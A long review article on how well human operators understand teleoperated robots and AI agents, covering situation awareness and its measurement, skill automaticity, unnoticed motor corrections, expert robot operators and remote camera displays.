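# How well operators understand what teleoperated robots and AI agents do

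## Who controls what, and what an operator needs to understand

Teleoperation means controlling a machine at a distance through a control device and a display. Engineers have worked on it for more than sixty years, for surgery, power plants, remote driving, care and exploration. Many remote machines now do part or most of their work by themselves. People have begun to hand over desk work in a similar way to AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that carry out a task in many steps by using tools such as a browser, files or a command line. A surgeon at a console, the pilot of an inspection drone and a programmer with a coding agent are each responsible for actions that a machine performs, and each knows little about those actions beyond what a screen shows. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with technical systems, ask how well such a person understands what the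 machine is doing, why that understanding lapses, and which displays help.

### Four arrangements

In direct teleoperation, the person makes every movement. *Teleoperation Bottlenecks*, by Varga and Haidegger, describes a trial in which participants used a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot to guide a loop along a bent wire without touching it. The participant moved a handle, and software turned that motion into motion of the robot's arm. Instead of direct sight and touch, the participant had a 3D view from a stereoscopic camera and felt forces through the handle, and used these to make the next correction. Even with a round-trip delay (the time from a command until its effect appears on the display) below 20 milliseconds, performance varied strongly with experience, and the force feedback helped practised operators but burdened novices. The trial had only five participants and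 did not measure workload, so it only illustrates the paper's larger claim that modern networks are already fast enough for most teleoperation and that the operator's perception, workload and training now set the limit.

Shared control combines the operator's command with a command from the robot's software into one movement. For *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams*, Senaratne, Tian and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who work with robots regularly, including pilots who fly drones through mines to build 3D models. When such a pilot pushes the stick forward, the drone's collision avoidance can hold it back from an obstacle. The pilot then sees on the tablet that the drone has moved less than commanded, and has to work out whether rock, a fault or the command itself is the reason before pushing the stick again. Because the software also affects the movement,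 the picture no longer shows only the effect of the pilot's command. One pilot described a drone that struggled to move because of dust. It could fly again with collision avoidance switched off, but the pilot alone then had to tell dust from solid objects, and could get it wrong.

Under supervisory control the machine acts by itself while a person sets goals, watches and intervenes. The operator of an apple-harvesting robot in the same interviews drives it to a tree with a joystick and parks it. The software then selects apples, plans a path and moves the arm. A screen shows its choices, and the operator can reject an apple, change the order or stop the arm. As long as all goes well, the operator decides only whether to step in, but that is hard to judge. Operators who had stopped the arm halfway later judged that it could safely have carried on in perhaps 30% of cases.

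A person who delegates work to an AI agent stops choosing the steps and usually stops seeing them as well. Suppose a programmer tells an agent that the dates on exported invoices are a day off for Australian customers, and asks it to fix the problem. The agent searches the files, edits some code, runs the tests, edits again, and returns a short summary with a list of changed lines. Along the way it may show a permission prompt, which asks the user to allow a particular action before it runs. The programmer then accepts the work, rejects it or asks for changes. That decision depends on reading, because most of an agent's actions are recorded only in a log, whereas a supervisor in an orchard can look up and see the arm. The summary also comes from the same system that did the work.

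One job can involve several of these arrangements. In a simulated search-and-rescue task that two of the interviewees knew, the operator could switch between driving the robot, sharing control and letting it drive itself.

### What there is to understand

The standard account of an operator's understanding comes from Mica Endsley, an American human-factors researcher, who in 1988 defined situation awareness at three levels. The operator perceives the elements that matter, understands what they mean, and projects what will happen to them in the near future. A drone pilot, for example, might read the battery gauge, see that the charge will barely cover the flight home, and foresee that the aircraft will have to land within a few minutes. Varga and Haidegger add two stages, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision through the controls.

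Projection depends on a mental model, meaning a person's beliefs about how a system works, which they use to explain and predict its behaviour. One of the drone pilots noticed a low battery but still brought the aircraft back late, mistakenly believing that the automatic fail-safes would always cope. Missing knowledge can cause as much trouble as false beliefs. An operator of the apple robot puzzled over the strange path its arm sometimes took, not knowing that the planning software computes eight possible solutions and picks one at random.

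From moment to moment, an operator in any of the four arrangements wants to know what the machine is doing, why, what it will do next, and "did I cause that?" Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014 that an artificial agent should show its current goals and actions, its reasoning, and its predictions with their uncertainty. Their scheme matches the first three questions but does not cover the operator's own part. One mine pilot picked the wrong type of waypoint, and the drone flew backwards. The same pilot recalled being confused by a backward flight until they found the explanation in the finished scan. Psychologists call the feeling of causing an action and its effects the sense of agency, and it did not help the pilot find the cause of such a movement.

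### How understanding falls behind

Understanding can fall behind the machine in four ways, and the interviews supply incidents for at least three.

*The operator's information is out of date.* One operator sent a rescue robot back to a door that had been open earlier, relying on memory instead of the current sensor data, and found the door closed. Delay and lost radio contact also leave operators with outdated information, even when they watch the screen all the time.

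*The person handles the action without noticing it.* They move their hands or click "allow" before paying attention to what they are doing. An artist who works with a milling robot went to change the tool without noticing that the tip was still feeding, and sparks flew. Practice makes such slips easier, because a well-practised skill needs little attention, which psychologists call automaticity.

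People can have wrong expectations of how a robot behaves. In an aircraft-parts workshop, a robot stopped moving while it planned its next move. A person thought it was broken and intervened, which disrupted the process.

Sometimes operators don't understand an agent's work because they haven't read it. This happens mainly with delegation, because an agent can produce more in an hour than its user will read in a day. A milder version occurs with robots. Two search-and-rescue operators were late to review objects that their robots had sent for confirmation because they were absorbed in one robot or one panel and hadn't looked at the part of the display that showed the information.

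The right fix depends on which of these has happened. A faster link updates an outdated picture but doesn't correct a wrong expectation. Extra readouts may correct the expectation, but they also add to the information that nobody reads.

### Measuring it

Endsley's own method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), needs a simulator. The experimenter freezes the simulation at unpredictable moments and asks the operator questions at all three levels, such as where the second robot is, whether it is stuck, and whether its battery will last to the exit. Each answer can be checked against the simulator's data. Self-ratings are much easier to collect. In the most common one, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators rate their own understanding after the run, along with the demands on their attention and how much attention they had available.

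Experimenters can test understanding by planting a fault, such as a failed sensor or a wrong line in a program, and recording whether the person notices and how soon. Senaratne and colleagues favour a related measure, the time between when a robot needs help and when the operator realises it. Comprehension tests suit finished work. For example, a programmer who has accepted an agent's changes explains what the new code does, or predicts its output for a case that the summary left out.

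Evidence for these tools is uneven. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of fourteen earlier systematic reviews, lists 38 of these tools and finds the most support for SAGAT. In a meta-analysis by Endsley, SAGAT detected the expected difference between conditions in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as designed. Endsley was evaluating her own technique, and studies that find an expected difference are more likely to be published, so the true figures are probably lower. Questioning operators without pausing the task or hiding the displays detected the expected difference in 64% of studies.

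Self-ratings mostly don't correlate with these probes. An operator who hasn't noticed a stalled robot has no reason to lower their rating because of it. The ratings seem to follow confidence instead, and a good result can raise them afterward. Workload also affects them. Some of the studies behind the 2026 review found that SART scores rise with reported workload, whereas *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found that operators of unmanned vehicles on an inspection task lost about 20% of their awareness as workload rose. A user's judgment of an agent's work may be unreliable too, since a fluent summary can make them feel they understand code they couldn't answer questions about.

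The objective tests also have limits. Some pause the task to question the operator, which can't be done in a real rescue, and a question about battery levels may teach the operator to watch the battery. Finding a planted fault is an imperfect measure of understanding, because a person may miss one bad line in a program they understand well or find it by luck in one they barely understand.

### Whether the concept explains anything

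Some critics hold that situation awareness is a new name for performing well. In 2004 Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel called it a "folk model", and Carsten and Vanderhaegen (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, summarise the criticism as circular reasoning, in which missing awareness explains the operator's error and the error is then used as proof that awareness was missing. Dekker later added that the term belongs to a culture of blaming individuals for the defects of systems. Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, had earlier argued that the term is valuable as a description, because it draws attention to how people and their surroundings together determine what matters, but misleading when researchers treat it as a cause inside the operator's head.

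In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), Endsley argues that criticisms of her model rest on misreadings. In the exchange that Carsten and Vanderhaegen introduce, she also argues that situation awareness is a distinct construct with theory behind it, that it helps designers see what to improve, and that using it doesn't imply blame.

The charge of circularity holds when the error is the only evidence of lost awareness, as can easily happen in an accident report. It doesn't hold when the experimenter freezes a simulation to score the operator's awareness separately from performance. Researchers can then check how strongly the two are correlated. Bakdash and five co-authors (2021) gathered 678 effects from 77 papers and found a mean correlation of 0.26, with a plausible range for single effects from −0.15 to 0.60. If awareness and performance were the same thing,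 the correlation should be much closer to 1, even allowing for noisy measures. But a correlation of 0.26 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in performance, which is little for something that many researchers treat as a main cause of it.

An earlier synthesis by Endsley had looked more favourable, but Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, object that it selected published effects by their statistical significance, which inflates the average. A newer meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), reports a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. The safest reading, close to Flach's, is that a low awareness score describes what a person did not know, but explaining why still requires examining the display, the delay,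 the workload or the training.

### How much an operator needs to know

Senaratne and colleagues distinguish the awareness a task requires at a given moment from the awareness the operator actually has. They think the two should match, whereas much research on displays assumes that more awareness is always better. An operator whose robot is picking apples without trouble needs to know very little, but needs to know a great deal when the arm works close to the canopy and might hit it. They draw the requirement as a band, because learning something slightly early or late often does no harm, and they name five ways an operator's awareness can fall outside it.

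| Gap | The operator... | Typical result | Interviewees who reported the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | realises late that the robot needs help | delayed action | 11 of 16 |
| Loss | never realises it | missed action | 9 of 16 |
| Inaccuracy | misreads the situation | faulty action; unnecessary action | 11 of 16; 5 of 16 |
| Incompleteness | knows only part of what matters | confusion over whether to act | 8 of 16 |
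| Excess | follows more than the task needs | needless load and fatigue | no specific example |

Identifying one of these gaps does not establish its cause. For example, an operator may recognise a problem late because the video lags or because they are fully occupied with another robot.

According to the interviewees, operators need to understand more when they face difficult terrain, danger, time pressure or a larger number of robots, and less when the machines are reliable. Greater autonomy usually reduces what they need to understand too. But in the simulated rescue task, the software could also change the level of autonomy, and the two operators who knew this reported that they then had to notice and judge each switch, and sometimes "fight for control". Operators can also reduce how much they need to understand. The artist with the milling robot, aware of not knowing enough, ran it at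 25% speed, which slowed the work but left less to understand per minute.

All 16 interviewees agreed that the level of awareness an operator needs varies. Their agreement should count for somewhat less because the interviewers first explained Endsley's model and then asked how the required level fluctuates, and because 14 of the 16 worked in robotics research or engineering. The argument against knowing everything depends most on the idea that an operator can have too much awareness, which the interviews support least. Senaratne and colleagues suggest that people may have trouble noticing excess awareness in themselves. Their argument against knowing everything is still plausible because attention is limited. An operator with six robots cannot follow each one in detail, and one interviewee said that operators should expect gaps in what they know.

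Their framework also brings back some of the old circularity. If the required level is whatever produces the best performance, a poor result will always seem to show that the operator knew too little. To avoid this, an experimenter has to set the requirement independently of performance, for instance by logging when a robot gets stuck. This is harder to do for an AI agent's finished work outside an experiment, because nobody knows in advance which changed line contains the error.

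## How practice makes control automatic

Controlling a remote machine takes less attention as people learn to do it. Tugal, Abe and colleagues report in *Factors Influencing Operator Expertise in Bilateral Telerobotic Operations* that a remote-handling operator at the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment in England, could take up to two years to become fully experienced. A novice has to think about which way to push a handle, which leaves little attention for the component at the end of the arm. With enough practice, the operator makes the right movement without thinking about it, works faster and has attention to spare, but may be less aware of what their hands are doing.

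### From instructions to habit

In *Human Performance* (1967), Paul Fitts and Michael Posner described three stages in learning a skill. Suppose a trainee is learning to slide a rod into a tube with a remote arm. In the cognitive stage, the trainee works out what to do, often in words: close the gripper, check the overhead camera, turn the wrist a little, push. Progress is slow and the mistakes are large. In the associative stage, the trainee refines a chosen method. A slight tilt in the camera image begins to prompt the matching turn of the wrist, and the separate steps merge. In the autonomous stage, the movement needs so little attention that the operator can discuss the next job while making it.

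Fitts and Posner described how a skill changes over weeks or years. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied technicians and control-room staff, looked at what a competent person does from one minute to the next. In 1983 he distinguished three levels of behaviour, which an expert moves between throughout the day. In skill-based behaviour, the person moves smoothly in response to what they see, without conscious control. In rule-based behaviour, they recognise a familiar situation and apply a stored procedure. In knowledge-based behaviour, no procedure fits, so they have to reason from a mental model of the system.

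Bomb-disposal operators who open a car door with a robot rely on quick reactions, practised procedures and deliberate thought. *Elicitation of trustworthiness requirements for highly dexterous teleoperation systems with signal latency* (Louca, Vrublevskis and colleagues, 2023) reports this example from interviews with 13 expert operators in nuclear maintenance, underwater work, bomb disposal and surgery. The gripper can slip as the door swings, and the operator has less than a second to notice and reposition it. One operator said that with experience you know whether you have a good grip. The operators also follow standard procedures, which they practise until they are automatic because they believe this saves decision time under pressure. Someone also had to think about the slipping grip to come up with another method, which was to fix a crowbar to the robot with tape and cable ties and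 hook the door open.

People can make mistakes when they keep treating a situation as routine after it has changed. The nuclear operators in the same interviews use arms with force feedback, which lets them feel the load on the remote arm through their controls. They said they can lose track of which way is down after rotating a camera view. If they then switch the force feedback back on and brace in the wrong direction, the remote arm falls, and they have less than a second to catch it before it hits something.

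Practice also makes people faster, and in a fairly regular way. Under the power law of practice, the time a person needs for the N-th trial is

T(N) = T1 × N^(−b)

where T1 is the time for the first trial and b sets how steeply the time falls. If the first attempt at the rod and tube takes 60 seconds and b is 0.3, the tenth takes about 30 seconds, the hundredth about 15 and the thousandth about 7.5. With this value of b, every tenfold increase in practice halves the time. A trainee who does ten trials a day would reach 15 seconds in ten days and would then need another ninety days to reach 7.5. On a graph with logarithmic axes the law gives a straight line with slope −b.

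A power curve often describes the average of many learners, whose individual curves may have a different shape. If each learner follows an exponential curve, every trial removes the same share of the time that practice can still save. Quick learners finish improving early, and the group's later progress comes from the slow ones. The average therefore improves by a shrinking share with each trial, much as a power curve does, although nobody in the group learns that way. The difference matters to trainers because an exponential learner reaches a plateau fairly soon, while a power-law learner goes on gaining a little for years. Both curves show only how long the task takes, and a trainee can become four times as fast without learning anything about why the arm behaves as it does.

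### Tools that people stop noticing

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger described this loss of attention to the tool in *Being and Time* (1927), well before anyone tried to measure it. While hammering goes well, a person attends to what they are building and not to the hammer's weight or shape. Heidegger calls the hammer in this state ready-to-hand. If it turns out to be too heavy, or a knot in the board stops the nail, the person notices the hammer, nail and board as obstacles, and the hammer is then unready-to-hand. If the person stops work and considers the hammer as an object with a certain weight and colour, it is present-at-hand. Heidegger thought that people encounter most things as ready-to-hand most of the time, and that the other two ways of encountering them derive from this one. By analogy, a robot operator doesn't notice the control handle while the arm follows it, notices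 it at once when it sticks, and studies it as an object only when something has to be repaired.

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that beginners apply rules they could recite, but with practice they become experts who see what a situation calls for and respond without deliberating. In his account, experts deliberate mostly when this stops working. He used the same idea to criticize the artificial intelligence programs of the 1960s and 1970s, which represented a hammer as a list of facts about its size, weight and material, although a person hammering has hardly any of those facts in mind.

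For a long time the main evidence for Heidegger's description was that many readers recognised their own experience in it. Dotov, Nie and Chemero (2010), in *A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand*, tried to test it in the laboratory. Participants had to keep a dot near the centre of an on-screen enclosure as it moved away from their mouse pointer, while counting backwards by threes aloud. About halfway through each one-minute trial, the mouse malfunctioned for a few seconds, so that the pointer still roughly followed the hand but jumped around its proper position. The researchers tuned the fault so that the task became difficult but most people could keep going.

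In the first experiment, six students each did six trials while a motion tracker recorded the hand on the mouse. The researchers wanted to know how strongly each small hand adjustment was related to earlier ones. They summed the hand's sideways acceleration over time, divided the result into windows of n samples, and removed the straight-line trend from each window. The typical size of what remained, F(n), grows roughly as n^α. If α is 0.5, the adjustments are unrelated to one another, like coin tosses. If α is higher, each adjustment is related to others made long before it. Some theorists take values near 1 as a sign that many processes on different timescales are working closely together. Dotov and colleagues reasoned that such a pattern where hand meets mouse would show person and tool acting as a single system.

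Before and after the fault, α was clearly above 0.5. During the fault it fell significantly but stayed slightly above 0.5, so the link between player and mouse weakened but didn't disappear. The researchers think this fits Heidegger's view that a troublesome hammer is still a hammer in use. They expect that players would give up and look at the mouse as a mere object if the pointer stopped responding altogether, but they didn't test this.

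The second experiment looked at attention. Thirteen people played one trial each, with the fault starting after 30 seconds and lasting six, and the researchers counted how many numbers each player spoke in every six-second stretch. They dropped two players who let the dot escape and two who forgot to start counting again after the fault. The other nine counted more slowly during the fault, then returned to their earlier pace, as one would expect if controlling the mouse had begun to take attention away from the counting.

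With samples of six and nine players, the study by Dotov and colleagues gives modest support to the claim that a failing tool takes attention away from other things, and much less to the idea that a person and a smoothly working tool form a single thinking system. The researchers did not measure where the players' attention went, and they concede that the slower counting could have other causes. Counting might have slowed just as much if the mouse had kept working and the dot had suddenly become harder to herd, but the study did not test this. Chasing a randomly jumping pointer also makes hand movements more random, whether or not the hand has stopped forming "one system" with the mouse. The fault in the first experiment lasted three seconds but the analysis used five-second blocks, so the figures for the fault include some normal movement. The researchers also did not ask the players whether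 they had been unaware of the mouse while it worked.

### Corrections that people don't notice

The mouse in that game failed badly enough to be obvious. Many faults in a remote machine are smaller, and people can compensate for quite large errors without knowing it.

Research on how well people track their own hand movements goes back to a 1963 experiment by the Danish psychologist T. I. Nielsen. In a well-known later version, Pierre Fourneret and Marc Jeannerod (1998) had people trace straight lines away from the body with the right hand while the display sometimes bent the visible path to one side. *Altered visual feedback from an embodied avatar unconsciously influences movement amplitude* (Bourdin, Martini and Sanchez-Vives, 2019) summarises the result: participants compensated for the distortion but consistently underestimated how far their own hand had deviated. They also did poorly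 when asked to show the hand's direction by drawing a line with their eyes closed.

Bourdin and colleagues studied the size and force of a movement rather than its direction. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a virtual body in place of their own, and repeatedly bent the right elbow to 90 degrees against an elastic band. The virtual arm either matched the real one, ran gradually ahead so that it appeared to reach 90 degrees when the real elbow had bent only 75, or lagged behind by the same amount. People bent the real arm less when the virtual arm ran ahead and more when it lagged, and their biceps worked harder in the lagging condition than in the leading one. Throughout, they had to watch the virtual arm closely to name the colour of a disc on its wrist, so they can't have missed the change by looking elsewhere. Their sense of agency stayed high in all three conditions.

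Only three of the 27 participants suspected that something had altered the arm's movements. The researchers excluded those three, and the other 24 all said they had made the same movement every time. The researchers asked only at the end of the experiment, so participants could have forgotten a brief doubt they had midway.

In *Motor equivalence in motor awareness* (2026), Fasola, Betka and colleagues had people steer a cursor to a target with a joystick, and also by leaning with the whole body in a supporting frame that tilted like a large joystick. In three quarters of the trials the cursor veered off by 7.5, 15, 22.5 or 30 degrees, and participants had to steer against the deviation. After every movement, they answered whether the movement on the screen had matched their own. The threshold, meaning the deviation at which a person answers "yes" half the time, averaged about 27 degrees for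 the hand and 22 for the whole body among the 20 people analysed. Uncorrected, a deviation of 27 degrees would carry a 10 cm movement about 4.5 cm to the side.

These figures are high compared with earlier studies, which had found that people accept deviations of up to 6.5 to 15 degrees as their own movement. The spread between people was wide, and some individual thresholds must lie above 30 degrees, the largest deviation tested, which makes the average uncertain. People were also less likely to notice deviations when they had to correct towards the middle of the screen, where correcting was easier. Participants were slightly more likely to report deviations when they had to name colours at the same time, although the extra task might be expected to hide them. People who were good at noticing deviations of the hand were mostly also good at noticing those of the body (a correlation of 0.71),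 which suggests that operators may differ in a general ability to notice deviations.

A person who answered "yes" in this experiment may still have noticed a difference and meant "close enough". Fasola and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that they can't fully tell whether people judged the cursor's movement or their own body's.

Typing provides a stricter test, since correcting a typing error takes several steps and looks deliberate. The typist stops, presses backspace, enters another letter and resumes the word. Pinet and Nozari (2022), in *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, collected 14,841 errors from experienced typists who typed dictated words of seven or eight letters in under two seconds each. After every word the typists reported whether they had made an error, and they had been told that corrected errors counted. In the trials where they had used backspace,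 they reported no error 19.2% of the time in the first of two experiments and 10.3% in the second.

In the second experiment, whenever someone had pressed backspace but denied making an error, the program asked whether they had tried to correct something. In 61% of these cases they still said no. Unreported corrections were slightly quicker than reported ones, with an average of 164 milliseconds between the backspace and the next key, compared with 182. Pinet and Nozari suggest that detecting an error automatically triggers a swap to the next most likely letter and, at the same time, a call for attention, and that the typist never learns of the swap if it finishes first.

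The typists might instead have noticed their corrections and forgotten them a second later. Pinet and Nozari tested this indirectly. They argue that forgetting should be most common in the middle of a word, as it is in the middle of a memorised list, and they found no such pattern. Typists in the second experiment also reported making a correction on 825 trials in which they had never pressed the backspace key. Some of the unreported corrections may therefore be reporting mistakes too, though it is harder to explain the difference in timing that way. Pinet and Nozari say that most people are conscious of most of their corrections.

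None of these studies involved an operator and a robot. If the results carry over, an operator whose camera has been knocked slightly off its axis could compensate for the error without noticing, finish the job and report that everything worked. Comparing a log of the operator's hand commands with the robot arm's actual movements would reveal the fault. Such compensation doesn't require long training on the particular task. Fasola's participants had only a short practice run before the deviations began, though they had practised reaching for things since infancy.

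### Whether experts still think about what they do

Skilled people often know little about their own movements. Pinet and Nozari cite a study in which expert typists were far better at hitting keys than at saying where the keys are. They also cite one in which typists believed they had correctly typed words that the computer had secretly corrected. *Tool use as distributed cognition* (Baber, Parekh and Cengiz, 2014) describes a more extreme case, an experiment in which patients with apraxia, a disorder of skilled movement, made the wrong motions when miming sawing from a photograph of a saw but not when holding a real one. Some of what people know about a tool seems to be available only while they are using it. If an investigator asks an operator after an accident which way the wrist turned, the operator may guess without realizing it.

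On Dreyfus's account, this is what expertise should look like. The opposing view is that experts go on thinking while they act, and that practice lets them think about things novices have no attention to spare for. The nuclear operators Louca and colleagues interviewed fit this view quite well. They are content to let a pre-programmed movement carry the arm through empty space, but they want full control as soon as it touches something. One explained that when you screw in a nut you have to find out, especially at the start, whether you have crossed the threads. Despite long practice, this operator still pays deliberate attention when a mistake is most likely.

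Much of the disagreement disappears if control can be partly automatic. Pinet and Nozari follow a 2006 review by the psychologists Agnes Moors and Jan De Houwer, which discusses the view that automaticity consists of separate features, such as running without awareness, and that a complex activity may have some of them and lack others. On this view, an operator's wrist can move without thought while the operator thinks hard about where the rod is going. Dreyfus could accept this. The main disagreement is over whether attention to the movement itself helps or hinders an expert.

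Typists failed to report 23% of their successful corrections but only 11% of the unsuccessful ones, so the corrections they did not notice were more likely to succeed. This may support Dreyfus, but Pinet and Nozari offer an explanation in which attention does no harm. In their account, when only one other letter competes with the wrong one, the correction is easy, usually right, and finished before the typist becomes aware of it. When several letters compete, the typist takes longer to choose, is more likely to choose wrongly, and has time to notice the problem. The difficulty of the error then causes both the awareness and the failure. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to direct experts' attention to their own movements and measure the effect on their performance.

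### What expert robot operators see and want to know

Tugal and colleagues compared four expert operators at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, who had about five years of experience, with six trainees who had nine months on average. Both groups used a pair of force-reflecting remote arms and watched the scene through five cameras. They sorted blocks by weight, slid a rod into a tube, fastened a bolt, unwound a cable and played a wire-loop game like the one in Varga and Haidegger's trial.

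The experts were on average 2.6 minutes faster. They moved the remote arms over shorter distances, more smoothly, and with the joints in positions that left more room to manoeuvre. In the wire-loop game they touched the wire 7.5 times on average, compared with 22.3 for the trainees. Fitts and Posner's stages and the power law predict such gains, but a comparison of two small groups can't separate the effect of practice from that of selection, since people who are bad at the work may leave it.

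Eye-tracking glasses showed that the two groups also looked at different things. Tugal and colleagues conclude that the experts made up for the missing depth in flat video by scanning several viewpoints, while the trainees stayed mainly with the camera whose view was closest to that of their own eyes. Some results for the separate tasks don't fit this pattern. The experts relied on the overhead camera alone when sliding the rod in and out, and the trainees checked the side cameras more often in the wire-loop game. Experts may have learned which view they need at each moment, which sometimes means looking at fewer screens.

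In the block-sorting task, the experts did worse than the trainees, averaging 0.75 errors each against 0.33. The blocks weighed 50 grams, 2 kilograms and 6 kilograms but looked alike, so the operators had to tell them apart by feel, and experts sometimes confused the light block with the medium one. In interviews they blamed their long experience with MASCOT, another remote-handling system, which passes less resistance of its own to the operator's hands. If they were right, they were still judging weight by how it felt on MASCOT. But the four experts made only three errors in total and the six trainees made two, which is far too few to show that experience made anyone worse at judging weight.

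Nobody told the operators whether they had sorted the blocks correctly, and most of them reported afterwards that they had performed well. Tugal and colleagues take this as a sign that operators are good at assessing themselves. But the operators made sorting errors, so these reports call for the same caution as self-ratings of situation awareness. Experts also rated their concentration higher than the trainees did. In the dispute about expert thinking, this is some evidence against the view that experts don't have to pay attention, though these are self-ratings from ten people.

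Louca and colleagues asked 13 operators what makes them trust a remote system and sorted the answers into requirements. Each requirement got three points for every operator who treated it as essential, two for "should have", one for "could have" and minus three for every operator who did not want it. The researchers then divided the total by 13. The highest-scoring requirement, with 2.54 out of a possible 3, was that operators have a thorough engineering understanding of what the system and its tools can and cannot do. Testing and training that move from simulation to physical mock-ups to the real job came next with 1.85, and many hours of practice with the particular system scored 1.54. The operators valued practice mainly as time to watch the machine behave as expected, and less as a way to polish their techniques.

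Operators whose control has become automatic still care a great deal about how the machine works, and Rasmussen's distinction suggests why. Habit serves an operator well until the arm does something unexpected. The operator then has to reason from a mental model, which hours of smooth operation do little to build. One bomb-disposal operator said that this understanding "differentiates between a user and a good user". Several also wanted warnings to include the cause of the fault. Louca and colleagues give the example of an overheating motor, where a message that the operator is gripping too hard is much more useful than one that only reports the temperature. Operators may also learn from it that they are gripping harder than they realized.

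The researchers asked experts what they want but did not test whether operators with more engineering knowledge control robots better. Operators outside surgery may also want this knowledge because most had trained as engineers and they often have to repair the machine themselves. The three surgeons also considered it essential to know their system's capabilities and quirks, but they were less interested in the mechanisms behind them. One said that surgeons simply have to learn each system because the training and limits differ between systems. Beyond that, the surgeons relied on the manufacturer's reputation and on its engineers, who are often present to explain errors as they occur.

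## Seeing and feeling through a robot

Experienced operators scan several cameras, which makes up for part of what they miss by not being at the site. Designers try to make up for more of it with wider or movable views, signals felt on the skin, and displays that several operators share. These designs often speed up the work, but few experiments have tested whether operators also know more about the robot and its surroundings.

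### What a camera and a screen leave out

People see roughly 200 degrees from side to side with both eyes. The operators of two humanoid robots in *Evaluating Lightweight Contact Feedback in Dual-Operator Collaborative Humanoid Teleoperation* (Graves, Kong and colleagues, 2026) had headset video that covered 90 degrees. They had to rely on memory for anything outside that view.

A flat picture also loses depth, because people judge nearby distances partly from the small difference between what their two eyes see. It makes size harder to judge too, so a kerb can look like a wall through a camera a hand's width above the floor.

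Someone walking through a room feels turns, tilts and stops in the inner ear and muscles. An operator sits still while the picture swings, and has to work out whether the robot turned, the camera panned or something in the room moved. Without touch feedback, the operator can't feel a gripper close on an object or a wheel catch on a pipe. People also know where their own elbows are without looking, but operators have to remember or guess where a robot's arms and rear corners are unless a camera shows them.

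### How an operator rebuilds a scene

In *Teleoperation Interfaces for Compact Demolition Robots* (Rodrigues, Wang and colleagues, 2026), construction workers in a trailer remotely drove a 78 cm wide demolition robot through an obstacle course. An operator might want to steer such a robot between two concrete blocks with only one forward camera.

The picture shows only the angle between the blocks, which depends on the width of the gap divided by its distance. A gap 1 metre wide seen from 4 metres and a gap 75 cm wide seen from 3 metres both span about 14 degrees, but the robot fits through only the wider one. The operator can tell them apart by comparing the gap with something of known size beside it, such as a brick, or by moving the robot. After the robot drives a metre forward, the wide gap spans about 19 degrees and the narrow one about 21. The operator can use this difference only if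 they know how far the robot has travelled. If its tracks slipped on rubble and it covered only 75 cm, the narrow gap would span 19 degrees too. With a single camera, a scene three quarters of the size, crossed at three quarters of the speed, produces the same pictures. Two cameras a known distance apart remove this ambiguity, though the difference between their pictures shrinks as objects get farther away.

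The operator then has to picture the robot's body in the scene, allowing for its width, which the camera may not show, and checking that the camera points where the robot is heading. If the camera is still turned slightly left after the last inspection, the gap appears in the wrong place. As the robot enters the gap, the blocks leave the camera's view and the operator steers from memory. An operator who starts turning then may hit a block with a rear corner, because the back of the robot clears the gap later than the camera does.

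In the demolition study, some workers used a standard display, a set of camera views modelled on commercial equipment. In interviews, they said that judging depth stayed difficult, particularly in narrow spaces and when approaching a target. The researchers did not report how accurately the workers judged gaps.

### Looking around instead of searching

Rebuilding a scene takes time. In the early 2000s, Jennifer Burke, Robin Murphy and colleagues observed operators of small tethered robots during a rescue exercise. Over five deployments, the robots stood still 49% of the time. The researchers also sorted the 272 statements the operators made to their teammates. Of these, 54% were about perceiving and understanding the situation (38% about the robot's state and position, 13% about the surroundings and 3% about the information gathered). Navigation accounted for 21% and search strategy for 16%.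 The operators talked far more about the robot than about the place they were searching, which fits the loss of bodily feeling described above.

Both figures are about one half, so the robots may have stood still because their operators were working out where they were, but the researchers had not yet tested that link. Fatigue also contributed, and the researchers suspected that the operators lacked a mental model of how a robot "sees".

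Observers also rated each operator's awareness from 1 to 5. The two operators rated highest talked more with their teammates and gave more instructions than the two rated lowest. Talking may have helped them understand, but four people is a very small sample, and someone who explains the scene aloud may also seem more aware to an observer.

### Inside, outside or wider

An obvious remedy is to change the view. *SPOT* (Fang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a first-person display for humanoid robots. A pair of fisheye cameras films the scene in front of the robot, and a virtual-reality headset shows it on the inside of a half-sphere around the operator. The operator can turn their head to look around without moving the robot. The software also corrects for the cameras' rotation, so the scene stays steady when the robot sways or turns.

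The researchers compared SPOT with a view that showed the robot from outside and with a conventional first-person view, a window of 110 by 70 degrees that followed the operator's head. Ten people, seven of them new to teleoperation, did each of four tasks 20 times with each view. The table gives the average time of successful trials and the success rate.

| Task | Outside view | Conventional first-person view | SPOT |
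|---|---|---|---|
| Recover an object dropped while walking | 25.7 s; 79.5% | 32.1 s; 96.5% | 19.7 s; 98% |
| Fetch an object that appears off to the side | 9.2 s; 99% | 11.2 s; 100% | 7.4 s; 100% |
| Fetch two objects from opposite sides | 13.6 s; 93.5% | 15.5 s; 99% | 9.8 s; 99.5% |
| Turn around, walk to a light switch and press it | 16.9 s; 8% | 18.2 s; 100% | 11.5 s; 100% |

With the outside view, operators could see the whole scene and didn't have to search for the object at the side. They were also faster than with the conventional view, but the times leave out failed trials, which makes the outside view look better than it was. The outside view made distances harder to judge, and operators lost track of the robot once it had turned. All seven novices failed the light-switch task.

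With the conventional view, operators could judge the space around the gripper but lost sight of one hand while working with the other. They took about a second to find the object at the side, compared with a tenth of a second in SPOT. But the whole trial took 3.7 seconds longer than in SPOT, so most of SPOT's time advantage came from something other than faster searching.

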